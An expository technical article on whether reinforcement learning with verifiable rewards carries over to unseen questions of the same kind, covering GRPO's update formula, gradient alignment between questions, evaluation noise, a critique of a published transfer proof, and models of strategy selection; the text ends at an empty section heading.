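# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards generalise to unseen questions of the same kind?

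## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and logic, where answers are easy to check. It became a standard stage in building "reasoning" models after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

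Success on the training questions has little value in itself, since someone usually knew the answers already. Developers want models to succeed on questions that weren't used in training. New questions of the same kind are the closest test of this. If RLVR raises a model's success on some questions, does it also raise success on others of that kind, and when does it fail to? In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it remarkable that the gains carry over to unseen questions and to some unseen domains. How far they carry over depends partly on what counts as "the same kind" and on which scores one compares.

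### One training step

In Lambert's example of a check, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts the final number in a box. A short program extracts that number, compares it with 77, and returns a binary reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming questions the check is usually a set of unit tests, which many different correct programs can pass. Both checks cover only the result, so flawed working that happens to arrive at 77 gets the same reward as sound working.

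A rollout is one complete response, including the working, that the model samples for a question during training. In the run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The success probability J_q is the chance that one response sampled from the current model answers question q correctly. Training aims to raise J_q on the training questions, but the algorithm can only estimate it. If k of G sampled responses (rollouts) are correct, the estimate is k/G.

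The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. If the rewards are r_1 to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. The algorithm raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to its size. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 7 of 8 are correct, the numbers tilt the other way: the lone failure gets −2.65 and each success only +0.38. The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and usually penalises drift away from a reference model.

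With binary rewards the whole update for one question reduces to a short formula, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved for the step before those limits and penalties:

update for q = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the gradient of the response's log-probability, averaged over the correct rollouts. Moving the model's parameters in this direction makes those responses more probable. s₋ is the same average over the wrong rollouts. The bracket is the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales the update. It is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct and 0.33 when one is.

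Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms follow, on average, the gradient of some increasing function of J_q. For GRPO with large groups, the function is close to the arcsine of √J_q. The choice of function affects how much weight each question gets when there are many training questions, but it doesn't change the goal when there is only one. With any of these functions, a step on question q moves the model, on average, in a direction that increases J_q. Whether the same step also raises J_r for another question r depends on how the gradients of the two questions align.

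### Groups without a learning signal

If all the rollouts for a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The algorithm has nothing to compare, and the question contributes nothing to that step except through any drift penalty. The chance of this is

J_q^G + (1 − J_q)^G

If a hard question has J_q = 0.02, all 8 rollouts fail with probability 0.98^8, or about 85%. The chance that all eight get the same result, right or wrong, is below 1% at J_q = 0.5 and rises again to 43% at J_q = 0.9. A question with J_q = 0 never produces a signal. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the algorithm gets around this, because training on correct answers cannot start if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one.

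Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted them in the logs of a training run on the MATH dataset, also with eight rollouts per question, and found 58.8% overall, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Such a rise probably happens partly because the model gets better at answering the questions. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, reports that the number of questions with only correct rollouts keeps growing during training. DAPO samples extra questions and discards the unanimous groups until the batch is full. This keeps those groups from diluting the training step, but the model learns nothing from the discarded questions.

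The size of a training set therefore overstates how many questions drive the updates, and hard questions contribute to the fewest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that hard, slowly improving questions contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. A training question can also improve during a step to which it contributed nothing, and that improvement must come mostly from the other questions in the batch. Transfer between questions can thus occur inside the training set as well as outside it.

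### What counts as a new question

A task family is a set of questions that share a structure and can be solved by the same methods. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses computer programs to generate questions from templates for 40 such families. Its arithmetic questions make the possible tests easy to tell apart. Suppose the training set includes the question "What is the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961?"

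| Test question | Example |
|---|---|
| A training question again | The highest common factor of 21385 and 2961 |
| A new question from the same distribution | The highest common factor of 3450 and 24380 |
| A harder or longer question | Two numbers whose highest common factor has seven digits |
| A question that combines trained skills | The greatest common divisor of two polynomials, after separate training on integer factors and polynomial roots |
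| A question from another subject | Writing a text that obeys stated formatting rules |

Testing a model on a question from its training set measures how well it has learned that question, and it could pass with a memorised answer. The central case is a new question from the same distribution, which has the same generator, range of difficulty and useful methods but different numbers. A held-out question is one kept out of training and used to measure transfer.

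Harder questions and questions that combine skills are borderline cases. To measure difficulty, Sun and colleagues give every question a complexity score, then train only on questions at or below a cutoff and test above it. In one of their geometry families, the training questions ask for the number of rectangles inside a regular octagon, and the test questions ask the same about a dodecagon. They also construct questions that resemble the training set but need a different approach, such as counting everything and subtracting the invalid cases where listing cases was enough in training. By the definition above, these questions fall outside the task family.

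Whether training on one subject generalises to another is a separate question, included here only as a contrast. For instance, in *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) train on mathematics and also test on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

When people write the questions, it is harder to define which ones are of the same kind. Without a generator, researchers usually divide one dataset into training and test questions. Labels also vary between papers. *DeepSeekMath* treats the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH as in-domain, because its training questions relate to them, and all other benchmarks, including Chinese-language ones, as out-of-domain. "Out-of-distribution" (drawn from a different distribution from the training questions) can therefore mean a harder problem, a translated one or an unrelated task, so interpreting a result with that label requires looking at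 the actual questions.

### The transfer effect and the generalisation gap

Two quantities both go by the name of generalisation. The transfer effect is the held-out score after training minus the held-out score before it. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the held-out score, both after training. Suppose a model starts at 30% on the training questions and at 30% on the held-out ones, and consider three invented runs:

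| Run | Training score after | Held-out score after | Transfer effect | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | +30 points | 2 points |
| B | 90% | 31% | +1 point | 59 points |
| C | 95% | 60% | +30 points | 35 points |

Run A has a large transfer effect and a small gap, run B has a small transfer effect and a large gap, and in run C both are large. The models from runs A and C do equally well on new questions, but anyone who looked only at the gap would prefer A. The gap after training equals the gap before, plus the rise on the training questions, minus the transfer effect. A growing gap therefore means that the training score rose by more than the held-out score, which may also have risen.

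*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 held-out questions. Scores on the training and held-out questions both improved for the first five epochs. After that, the training score rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while the held-out score stayed near 72%. The gap (training score minus held-out score) therefore rose from about −3 points to about +5, even though the model kept its earlier transfer to held-out questions. The gap also depends on how hard the two sets are, which is why it could be negative at epoch 5.

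Training scores alone are a poor guide to transfer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a 2026 paper on programs with machine-checked proofs, found that reward and held-out success rose together throughout. But *CircuitLens* (2026), which compared several ways of selecting training questions, found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and benchmark accuracy across its runs. The selection with the lowest final reward, 0.265, led to the best score on GSM8K. This can happen because hard questions yield low rewards however much the model learns from them.

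The score before training also needs care, because the base model, meaning the model before the RLVR run in question, may lose marks just for putting its answers in the wrong format. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports programming scores between 7.3 and 73.2 for different runs after one epoch, and attributes most of that spread to how quickly each run learned the response format. A transfer effect can therefore include gains from learning the format, as well as scoring errors.

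### One attempt or many

Most studies report pass@1, which is the average of J_q (the chance that one sampled response is correct) over the test questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, which for a single question is 1 − (1 − J_q)^k. The hard question with J_q = 0.02 has a pass@8 of 15% and a pass@256 of over 99%.

Whether training appears to transfer can depend on which of the two measures is used. A model that solves every question half the time and a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 99.6% and 50%. In the run by Chen and colleagues, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Below, transfer means a change in pass@1 unless otherwise stated.

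### How large a change has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions and answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population, which is also what a claim about "questions of the same kind" presupposes. If the model gives one answer to each of n questions and scores s, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

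The standard error is about 1.8 points for 500 questions at 80% accuracy, and about 8 points for 30 questions at 25%. A transfer effect is the difference between two such measurements. If one treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or about 11 points for the small test. A rise of less than about 22 points on that test would not be significant at the usual 5% level, and many published gains on AIME are smaller than that.

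Averaging over repeated samples makes pass@1 less noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On those problems, with 8 answers per question, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8, so pass@k is the noisier measure. With 32 answers, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured 0.7 to 1.2 points for pass@1. Four times as many answers should halve the standard deviation, and the pass@1 figures are roughly consistent with that, although they come from different models.

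Sampling more answers to each question cannot remove the variance that comes from which questions are in the test. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited resampling removes two thirds of the total variance. On 30 questions, the remaining third would still give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on a fixed test never reveal this remaining variance, because the questions are the same each time.

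The better remedy is to pair the results by computing the change on each held-out question, then the standard error of those changes. Questions that are hard before training tend to be hard afterwards, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that pairing the questions and averaging over several answers reduces the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

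Even when a trained model's performance is measured perfectly, it depends partly on chance in the training run. *Where and What to Reward?* trained one recipe with two random seeds, and the resulting models differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *Consensus as Privileged Context* found a variation of only 0.3 points across three runs of its own method. A comparison with one run per method cannot show how large this variation is.

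## The gradient argument for transfer between questions

A training step on one question changes parameters that the model also uses for every other question. In the simplest theory of transfer, the effect of one small step on question q on the model's probability of answering another question r correctly depends, to a first approximation, on a single number, which can be positive, zero or negative. One paper argues that, within a task family, the step also moves every possible response to r in the right direction, but this claim needs much stronger assumptions.

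### The first-order formula

The gradient ∇J_q has one entry for each model parameter, giving the rate at which J_q changes as that parameter increases. A step of size η along the gradient adds η∇J_q to the parameters.

For any small change d in the parameters, J_r changes by about ∇J_r · d. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Putting d = η∇J_q gives

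change in J_r ≈ η (∇J_r · ∇J_q)

The error shrinks with the square of η, so for a small enough step the sign of the inner product determines whether the step helps or hurts r. If it is positive, the gradients are aligned and a step that helps q also helps r. If r is q itself, the inner product is the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative.

The formula is symmetric, so if a step on q helps r, a step of the same size on r helps q by the same amount. GRPO multiplies each question's gradient by its own positive factor, so the two amounts can differ, but on average they have the same sign. When a batch contains many questions, their effects on r add up, so performance on r can improve overall even if some of them reduce it.

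Two questions that used entirely separate parameters could not affect each other, because every product in the sum would be zero. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* on a transformer small enough to analyse exactly. The model had 101,706 parameters, and the task had 64 single-digit multiplication questions and 100 possible answers. The researchers made the checker accept one chosen wrong answer to each question as well as the right one, then varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

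Before training, the wrong answer held an average of 12.8% of the accepted probability across questions. After training, it held 2.5% if each question had its own wrong answer and 16.0%, with a standard error of 5 points, if all 64 questions shared one. With one network for all the questions, the wrong answer's share rose by 2.1 points with each doubling of the number of questions that accepted the same wrong answer. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the rise was 0.2 points per doubling. Where each question had its own wrong answer, the share fell to about the same low level with shared or separate networks. But the odds of the wrong answer against the right one fell further in the shared network, which shows that training on the other 63 questions also pushed those odds down.

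### The gradient gap

The score vector of a response is the gradient of its log-probability. The GRPO update in the previous section used its averages over the correct and incorrect rollouts, s₊ and s₋. Let g₊ and g₋ be the same averages over all the correct and incorrect responses that the model could give, with each response weighted by its probability. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, show that

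∇J_q = J_q (1 − J_q) (g₊ − g₋)

They call g₊ − g₋ the gradient gap. J_q is the total probability of the correct responses, and differentiating it gives ∇J_q = J_q g₊. The incorrect responses have the remaining probability, so ∇J_q = −(1 − J_q) g₋ as well. Solving for g₊ and g₋ and subtracting proves the formula. The two identities also show that g₊ and g₋ always point in exactly opposite directions, which is a problem for the stronger claim below.

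Using the gap for both questions, the first-order formula becomes

change in J_r ≈ η × J_q (1 − J_q) × J_r (1 − J_r) × (gap of q · gap of r)

Only the last factor can be negative. The other factors make transfer small when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on either question. J(1 − J) is 0.25 for a question that the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one that it solves 2% of the time. If the gaps are equally aligned, the first question therefore gains about 13 times as many percentage points as the second.

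Suk and Duan also prove a version for the log-odds, log(J/(1 − J)), with an explicit error bound. It holds for any update direction, so it covers updates from other questions. In a simulation, they trained a simple policy to choose among 100 options, where the best option depended on a list of ten numbers. They trained it on 100 such lists and tracked its success on 500 randomly drawn ones. It improved quickly on some of these and hardly at all on others, and improvement was faster where the updates were about as well aligned with the test list as with the training lists.

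### An example with two methods

Suppose a model has two ways to find the highest common factor of two numbers. Method A breaks both numbers into primes, and method B is Euclid's algorithm of repeated division. A single parameter θ, shared by all questions, sets the model's probability of choosing A to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. Each method has an invented, fixed success rate on each question.

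On q, method A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with 0.4, so J_q = 0.6. The gradient has only one entry, 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1. A step with η = 1 adds 0.1 to θ, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.525. The table shows the effect on q and on two new questions, r and t.

| Question | Success with A | Success with B | Gradient | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (trained) | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.100 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
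| r | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.050 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| t | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.075 | 0.450 | 0.4425 |

The formula predicts these changes closely: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for r and 0.1 × (−0.075) = −0.0075 for t.

We can calculate the gradient gap by comparing pairs of rollouts. Two thirds of the correct responses to q use A, but only a quarter of the incorrect ones do. If we draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, half the time the correct one uses A and the incorrect one uses B, and the update moves θ towards A. One time in twelve, the correct one uses B and the incorrect one uses A, and the update moves θ towards B. In the remaining cases both use the same method and θ doesn't move. The difference, 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, is the gradient gap, and 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/12 gives the gradient of 0.1 again. The first-order formula describes the average step, so a single small group of rollouts can still move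 θ in the wrong direction.

All three questions belong to one task family, since both methods can solve them. Yet training on q improves performance on r and harms it on t. The effect on a new question depends on whether the method that works better on q also works better on that question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) proves a more general result of this kind, in which the overlap between questions determines which preferences carry over but not whether they improve performance on the new question.

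If training on q continued, the model would eventually always choose A. Its success rate would rise to 0.7 on r and fall to 0.3 on t. Improvement in how well the model carries out each method, which the example leaves out, could easily change the result for t. After the first step, a rise of 1.4 percentage points in A's success rate on t would cancel the loss.

### The claim that every response moves the right way

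Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *TRAPO*, which introduces a method for training on a few questions with known answers and many without. The appendix argues that learning should carry over from the first group to the second. According to Proposition A.6, if questions q and r come from one task family and are similar in structure and difficulty, a GRPO step on q raises the probability of every correct response to r and lowers that of every incorrect response. Such sign-determined transfer would rule out cases like question t.

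The argument begins with the GRPO update. Write p₊ for the advantage of a correct rollout for q and −p₋ for that of an incorrect one, where p₊ and p₋ are both positive. For any response τ to question r, the log-probability then changes by about

η × score(τ) · [p₊ × (sum of correct rollouts' scores) − p₋ × (sum of incorrect rollouts' scores)]

This holds for a small, plain gradient step on rollouts from the current model, before GRPO's limits on the update take effect. The paper's derivation has a stray minus sign because it treats the objective as a loss to be minimised, but its final formula has the right sign.

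The next ingredient is an assumption about the inner products between score vectors, in the limit of an infinitely wide network:

- (i) Every correct response to r has a positive inner product with every correct response to q.
- (ii) Every incorrect response to r has a positive inner product with every incorrect response to q.
- (iii) The inner product is zero whenever one response is correct and the other is incorrect.

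These inner products form a neural tangent kernel. In the theory of very wide networks, such a kernel settles to fixed values and hardly changes during training. To motivate the signs of the inner products, Yang and colleagues argue that correct answers to similar questions activate overlapping sets of neurons, while correct and incorrect responses are conflicting patterns whose gradients become nearly orthogonal in networks with very many parameters.

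The proof then has two cases. If τ is correct, its inner products with the correct rollouts are positive by (i), and those with the incorrect rollouts are zero by (iii), so its log-probability rises. If τ is incorrect, its inner products with the correct rollouts are zero by (iii). Those with the incorrect rollouts are positive by (ii) but enter with a minus sign, so τ's log-probability falls.

According to Corollary A.7, GRPO favours solutions along directions in which the correct responses of a task family align, which helps the model generalise even from few labelled questions. The paper uses this result as a step towards bounding the error on unlabelled questions.

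### How much the assumption already contains

The assumption contains almost all of the conclusion, because it fixes the sign of every term in the update formula and the proof only adds the terms up. The phrase "same task family" adds no further condition. If the inner products for two questions have other signs, the proposition doesn't apply to them, however similar the questions look. Finding out whether it applies to real questions therefore requires measuring these signs.

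The three parts of the assumption also contradict each other. Suk and Duan's identities imply that

J_q g₊ + (1 − J_q) g₋ = 0

so any response to r that has a positive inner product with g₊ must have a negative one with g₋. By part (i), a correct response to r has a positive inner product with every correct response to q, and therefore with their average g₊. By part (iii), its inner product with g₋ is zero. Both cannot be true if J_q lies strictly between 0 and 1. The identity holds at every width, so taking the limit of an infinitely wide network doesn't remove the conflict.

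Suk and Duan's appendix gives a small example in which each question has one correct and one incorrect response, each with its own parameter. Questions q and r share both parameters, and the model answers each correctly 80% of the time. The score vector is (0.2, −0.2) for the correct response and (−0.8, 0.8) for the incorrect one. The inner product of a score vector from q with one from r is 0.08 if both responses are correct, 1.28 if both are incorrect and −0.32 if only one is correct. Parts (i) and (ii) hold and part (iii) fails, but the conclusion is still true, because a step on q raises the probability of the correct response to r and lowers that of the incorrect one.

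Part (iii) can therefore go without harming the argument. If a correct response to r is aligned with the correct responses to q on average, the incorrect rollouts for q push it up as well. What remains doubtful is the word "every". In the two-method example, the responses to r fall into four types:

| Type of response to r | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, correct | 0.350 | 0.367 |
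| Method A, incorrect | 0.150 | 0.157 |
| Method B, correct | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| Method B, incorrect | 0.250 | 0.238 |

J_r rises from 0.600 to 0.605, as before, but correct responses by method B become less likely and incorrect responses by method A become more likely. The same happens on q itself, where the probability of correct responses by method B falls from 0.200 to 0.190. So a step can make some correct responses less likely even on the question it trains on, and similarity between questions can't guarantee that every correct response to another question becomes more likely.

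### Shared text and different mistakes

Part (iii) is especially hard to believe for long responses. The score vector of a response is the sum of one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose that a correct and an incorrect solution to q share their first 190 tokens, and therefore the vectors for those tokens, and differ only in the last ten, where the incorrect one gets a subtraction wrong. A correct response to r could have a positive inner product with the correct solution and exactly zero with the incorrect one only if the incorrect solution's last ten tokens cancelled the contribution of the 190 shared tokens, which there is no reason to expect.

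The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so if all rollouts begin with the same words, the vectors for those words cancel in the update. Li and colleagues prove the equivalent result for exact gradients, where any part of the inner product that is the same for all responses to the training question drops out.

If only some rollouts share an opening, the push on it is the sum of their advantages. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct rollouts each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. Suppose four of the eight share an opening. If one of the four is correct, the push is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If two are correct, it is about +2.3. The opening becomes more likely if the rollouts that use it do better than the group as a whole. Transfer therefore depends on how correct responses differ from incorrect ones, while the assumption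 in *TRAPO* concerns whole responses, including the text they share.

Part (ii) requires every mistake on q to be aligned with every mistake on r. But a response to q may contain an arithmetic slip while a response to r misreads the question, and it isn't clear why making one mistake less likely should make the other less likely.

In a small network, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between score vectors for different questions, which is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths and ranges from −1 to 1. The vectors for the chosen wrong answers were clearly aligned only when all questions had the same wrong answer. Their cosine then averaged 0.29, compared with 0.02 when each question had its own. Even with the same wrong answer, 13% of the inner products were negative.

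The gradients for correct answers to different questions were barely aligned either, with an average cosine of 0.03. But multiplication tables may be an unfavourable case for transfer. The network gives a two-digit answer without working, so the questions have no written method in common. Long written solutions to different questions have more in common.

### What positive transfer requires

Success on r can rise under a much weaker condition than the one in *TRAPO*. Since ∇J_q = J_q g₊ for any question,

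∇J_r · ∇J_q = J_r J_q × (g₊ of r · g₊ of q)

To first order, J_r rises if the average score vectors g₊ of the correct responses to the two questions have a positive inner product. This is part (i) with "every" replaced by "on average". In the two-method example, g₊ is 0.167 for q, 0.083 for r and −0.167 for t. It is negative for t because most correct responses to t use method B.

For each question, g₋ is g₊ reversed and rescaled, so if the average gradients for correct responses to two questions are aligned, those for incorrect responses are too. The argument therefore requires no separate condition on the mistakes. Two particular mistakes can have nothing in common, but the averages still align because incorrect responses tend to lack whatever the correct ones share.

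Li and colleagues also give a condition, taken from earlier work, for a single response to r. The response's log-probability rises if its inner product with the rewarded responses to q is larger, on average, than its inner product with the unrewarded ones. This too holds for networks of any width. Success on r doesn't require every correct response to meet this condition, because gains for some can outweigh losses for others.

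If questions q and r are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average of ∇J_r · ∇J_q equals the squared length of the average gradient, which cannot be negative. So on average, and to first order, a small step on one question cannot reduce success on another from the same distribution. This requires no assumption about particular pairs of questions.

The average inner product can be positive even when many pairs of questions harm each other. Suppose that half the questions in a family are like q in the two-method example and half are like t. Training on one question then helps others of its type and harms those of the other type. The average gradient is (0.1 − 0.075)/2 = 0.0125, so the average inner product is 0.0125², or about 0.00016, far smaller than the 0.01 for two questions like q.

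Davis and Recht showed that GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of the arcsine of √J_q, so the guarantee is for the average of that function rather than average success. Average success usually moves in the same direction, but it can move the other way because GRPO gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

Weak alignment between gradients can still matter when there are many questions. In Li and colleagues' network, each question has only one correct answer, so a cosine of 0.03 between correct answers is also the cosine between the questions' gradients under an accurate checker. If all the gradients had the same length, the other 63 questions in a batch would together contribute about 1.9 times as much to learning a question as its own gradient does (63 × 0.03). Cosines between whole subjects are also small in language models, and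 some are negative. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that nearly all of them stayed within 0.15 of zero during training.

### From one small step to a training run

The first-order formula describes one training step, but a run has hundreds or thousands. The infinite-width limit in *TRAPO* is meant to extend the argument to the whole run. If the inner products stayed constant, their signs at the start of training would determine the direction of transfer throughout.

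Real networks have finite width, and their representations change as they learn. Two questions' gradients may be unrelated at first and become aligned once the model has learned a method that works for both, or they may start aligned and become unrelated. A theory with a fixed kernel leaves out these changes, although learning a common method is one of the main reasons to expect transfer.

Even in the limit, only the kernel of the network's raw outputs, before they are turned into probabilities, stays fixed. The score vectors also depend on the probabilities, which training is meant to change. In the two-response case, the inner product between the correct responses' score vectors falls from 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time to 0.02 when it succeeds 90% of the time, although the raw outputs depend on the parameters in the same way throughout.

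The sign can also change during training. Li and colleagues analysed a wrong answer that the checker accepts for some questions and rejects for others. Under simplifying assumptions, training makes that answer more likely as long as a large enough share of its probability falls on questions where the checker accepts it. The required share equals the model's current pass rate, which rises during training, so the answer can become more likely at first and less likely later.

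Training can also fail if the steps are too large. Suk and Duan constructed a question with one correct and two incorrect responses on which every update is positively aligned with the gradient gap. If the step size is too large, the success rate still falls at every step and tends to zero, because the neglected second-order term outweighs the first-order gain. They expect language models to face this danger, since they usually have many varied ways to be wrong and few ways to be right. They also point out that a step size that is safe for some questions may be too large for others. Developers can't tune the step size for questions they haven't seen.

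The optimiser also matters. Adam, which Li and colleagues used in most of their experiments, rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the update no longer follows the gradient exactly and the sign of the inner product no longer determines the outcome. With Adam, all ten runs at each of the three smallest learning rates reduced a wrong answer that was accepted for only one question, while all ten at each of the two largest increased it. A simpler model, a table with separate parameters for each question, showed a similar change with step size, so large steps seem to cause it within single questions, without transfer between them.

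The guarantee for averages also weakens over a run. It requires the training question and the new question to be interchangeable draws from one distribution, which is true at the first step and stays true if every step uses fresh questions. But most runs go through the same questions several times. After the first pass, the parameters depend on the training questions, so a new question is no longer interchangeable with them. Further steps can then raise success on the training set while leaving success on new questions unchanged or even lowering it.

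## Models of strategy choice and proofs for small transformers

Under the gradient argument, transfer depends on what the correct responses to two questions have in common, but the argument doesn't specify what that is. Several theories do, using models simple enough to analyse over a whole training run. In some, the questions share a choice between methods, and in others they share a rule for finding the next step. The simplifications matter as much as the results, because some of them rule out by assumption the ways transfer could fail.

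### Choosing a reasoning pattern

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, divide answering into two stages. The model first chooses a reasoning pattern, such as checking each step as it goes or checking everything at the end, and then carries it out. It chooses pattern r with probability π(r), and r leads to a correct answer with probability s(r). Their central assumption is that s(r) stays constant during training, so training can change only π(r).

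Training maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The best possible choice probabilities are then

π_new(r) = π_base(r) × exp(s(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that two patterns start out equally likely and succeed 60% and 50% of the time. With β = 0.1, the model ends up choosing the better one 73% of the time. With β = 0.001, which Chen, Li and Zou give as a typical value, it practically always does.

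The formula describes where training should end, but reaching that point can take a long time. Chen, Li and Zou also analysed gradient training without the penalty, in a model with one adjustable parameter per pattern. The parameter for pattern r grows at the rate π(r) × (s(r) − average success), so a good pattern's parameter grows slowly if the model rarely tries that pattern. The starting probabilities below come from one of their examples, and the success rates are invented. Average success is 0.515.

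| Pattern | Probability at the start | Success rate | Growth of its parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.019 |
| Second best | 0.70 | 0.6 | +0.060 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.079 |

The second-best pattern gains three times as fast as the best one, whose probability falls slightly at first. The second-best pattern's parameter keeps growing until the average success rate passes 0.6. If the model's initial success rate is higher than that of every pattern except the best, training skips this phase and converges quickly. For the slow case, Chen, Li and Zou prove an upper bound on the delay, and this bound grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. The bound doesn't prove that a long delay occurs, but they saw a slow start in a simulation and in a run on long arithmetic expressions.

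Their experiments also covered harder mathematics questions and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target by adding and subtracting given numbers. After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often. To measure each pattern's success rate, the researchers had the models continue partial responses that already followed that pattern. These rates often stayed about the same, most clearly in Countdown, but not always. If the rates are assumed to be constant, a model's accuracy can't exceed the success rate of its best pattern.

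The theory models only one question, so applying it to transfer means treating that question as a whole task family, with a single choice of pattern for all its members. Training then favours the pattern with the highest average success, which helps on most new questions but can harm performance on those that need another pattern, like question t in the two-method example. A model that can tell the questions apart can avoid this harm. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems.

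Several patterns may always succeed on the training questions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case for GRPO and found that the pattern most common at the start takes over. These patterns may not work equally well on new questions, and the reward does not favour the more general ones.

### Traits that spread

A reasoning pattern is one example of a trait, meaning any measurable property of a response. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how the average of a trait changes in one training step. Let z be the trait's score for a response, and let ω be the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. The new average of z equals the old model's average of ω × z. Since ω itself averages 1, subtracting the old average of z leaves

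change in the average trait = Cov(ω, z)

where Cov is the covariance. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A second term appears if the score of the same response can change between steps, as it can for measurements of the model's internal activity.

A trait therefore spreads if the responses that have it gain probability. Reward affects the equation only through ω. On a training question, rewarded responses tend to gain probability, so traits associated with success tend to spread. On a held-out question, ω already includes any transfer that took place. If the trait is correctness, the equation means only that success rises when correct responses become more likely. This is why Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

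Their experiments are more informative about transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions, and the runs differed in how often the hint was right. They then tested the models on a fixed set of 512 questions with wrong hints, and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

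Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect. Following the hint probably worked better in training whenever hints were right more often than the model's own arithmetic. That strategy transferred to new questions, where it always gave a wrong answer. The test hints were less reliable than the training hints, so this isn't a failure within one distribution.

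In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tracked 15 features of its internal activity on held-out questions. Features associated with correct answers at the start of training generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 steps, but accuracy on the training batches kept rising after that, so the later improvement must have come from something other than these features.

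### Why short chains can teach long ones

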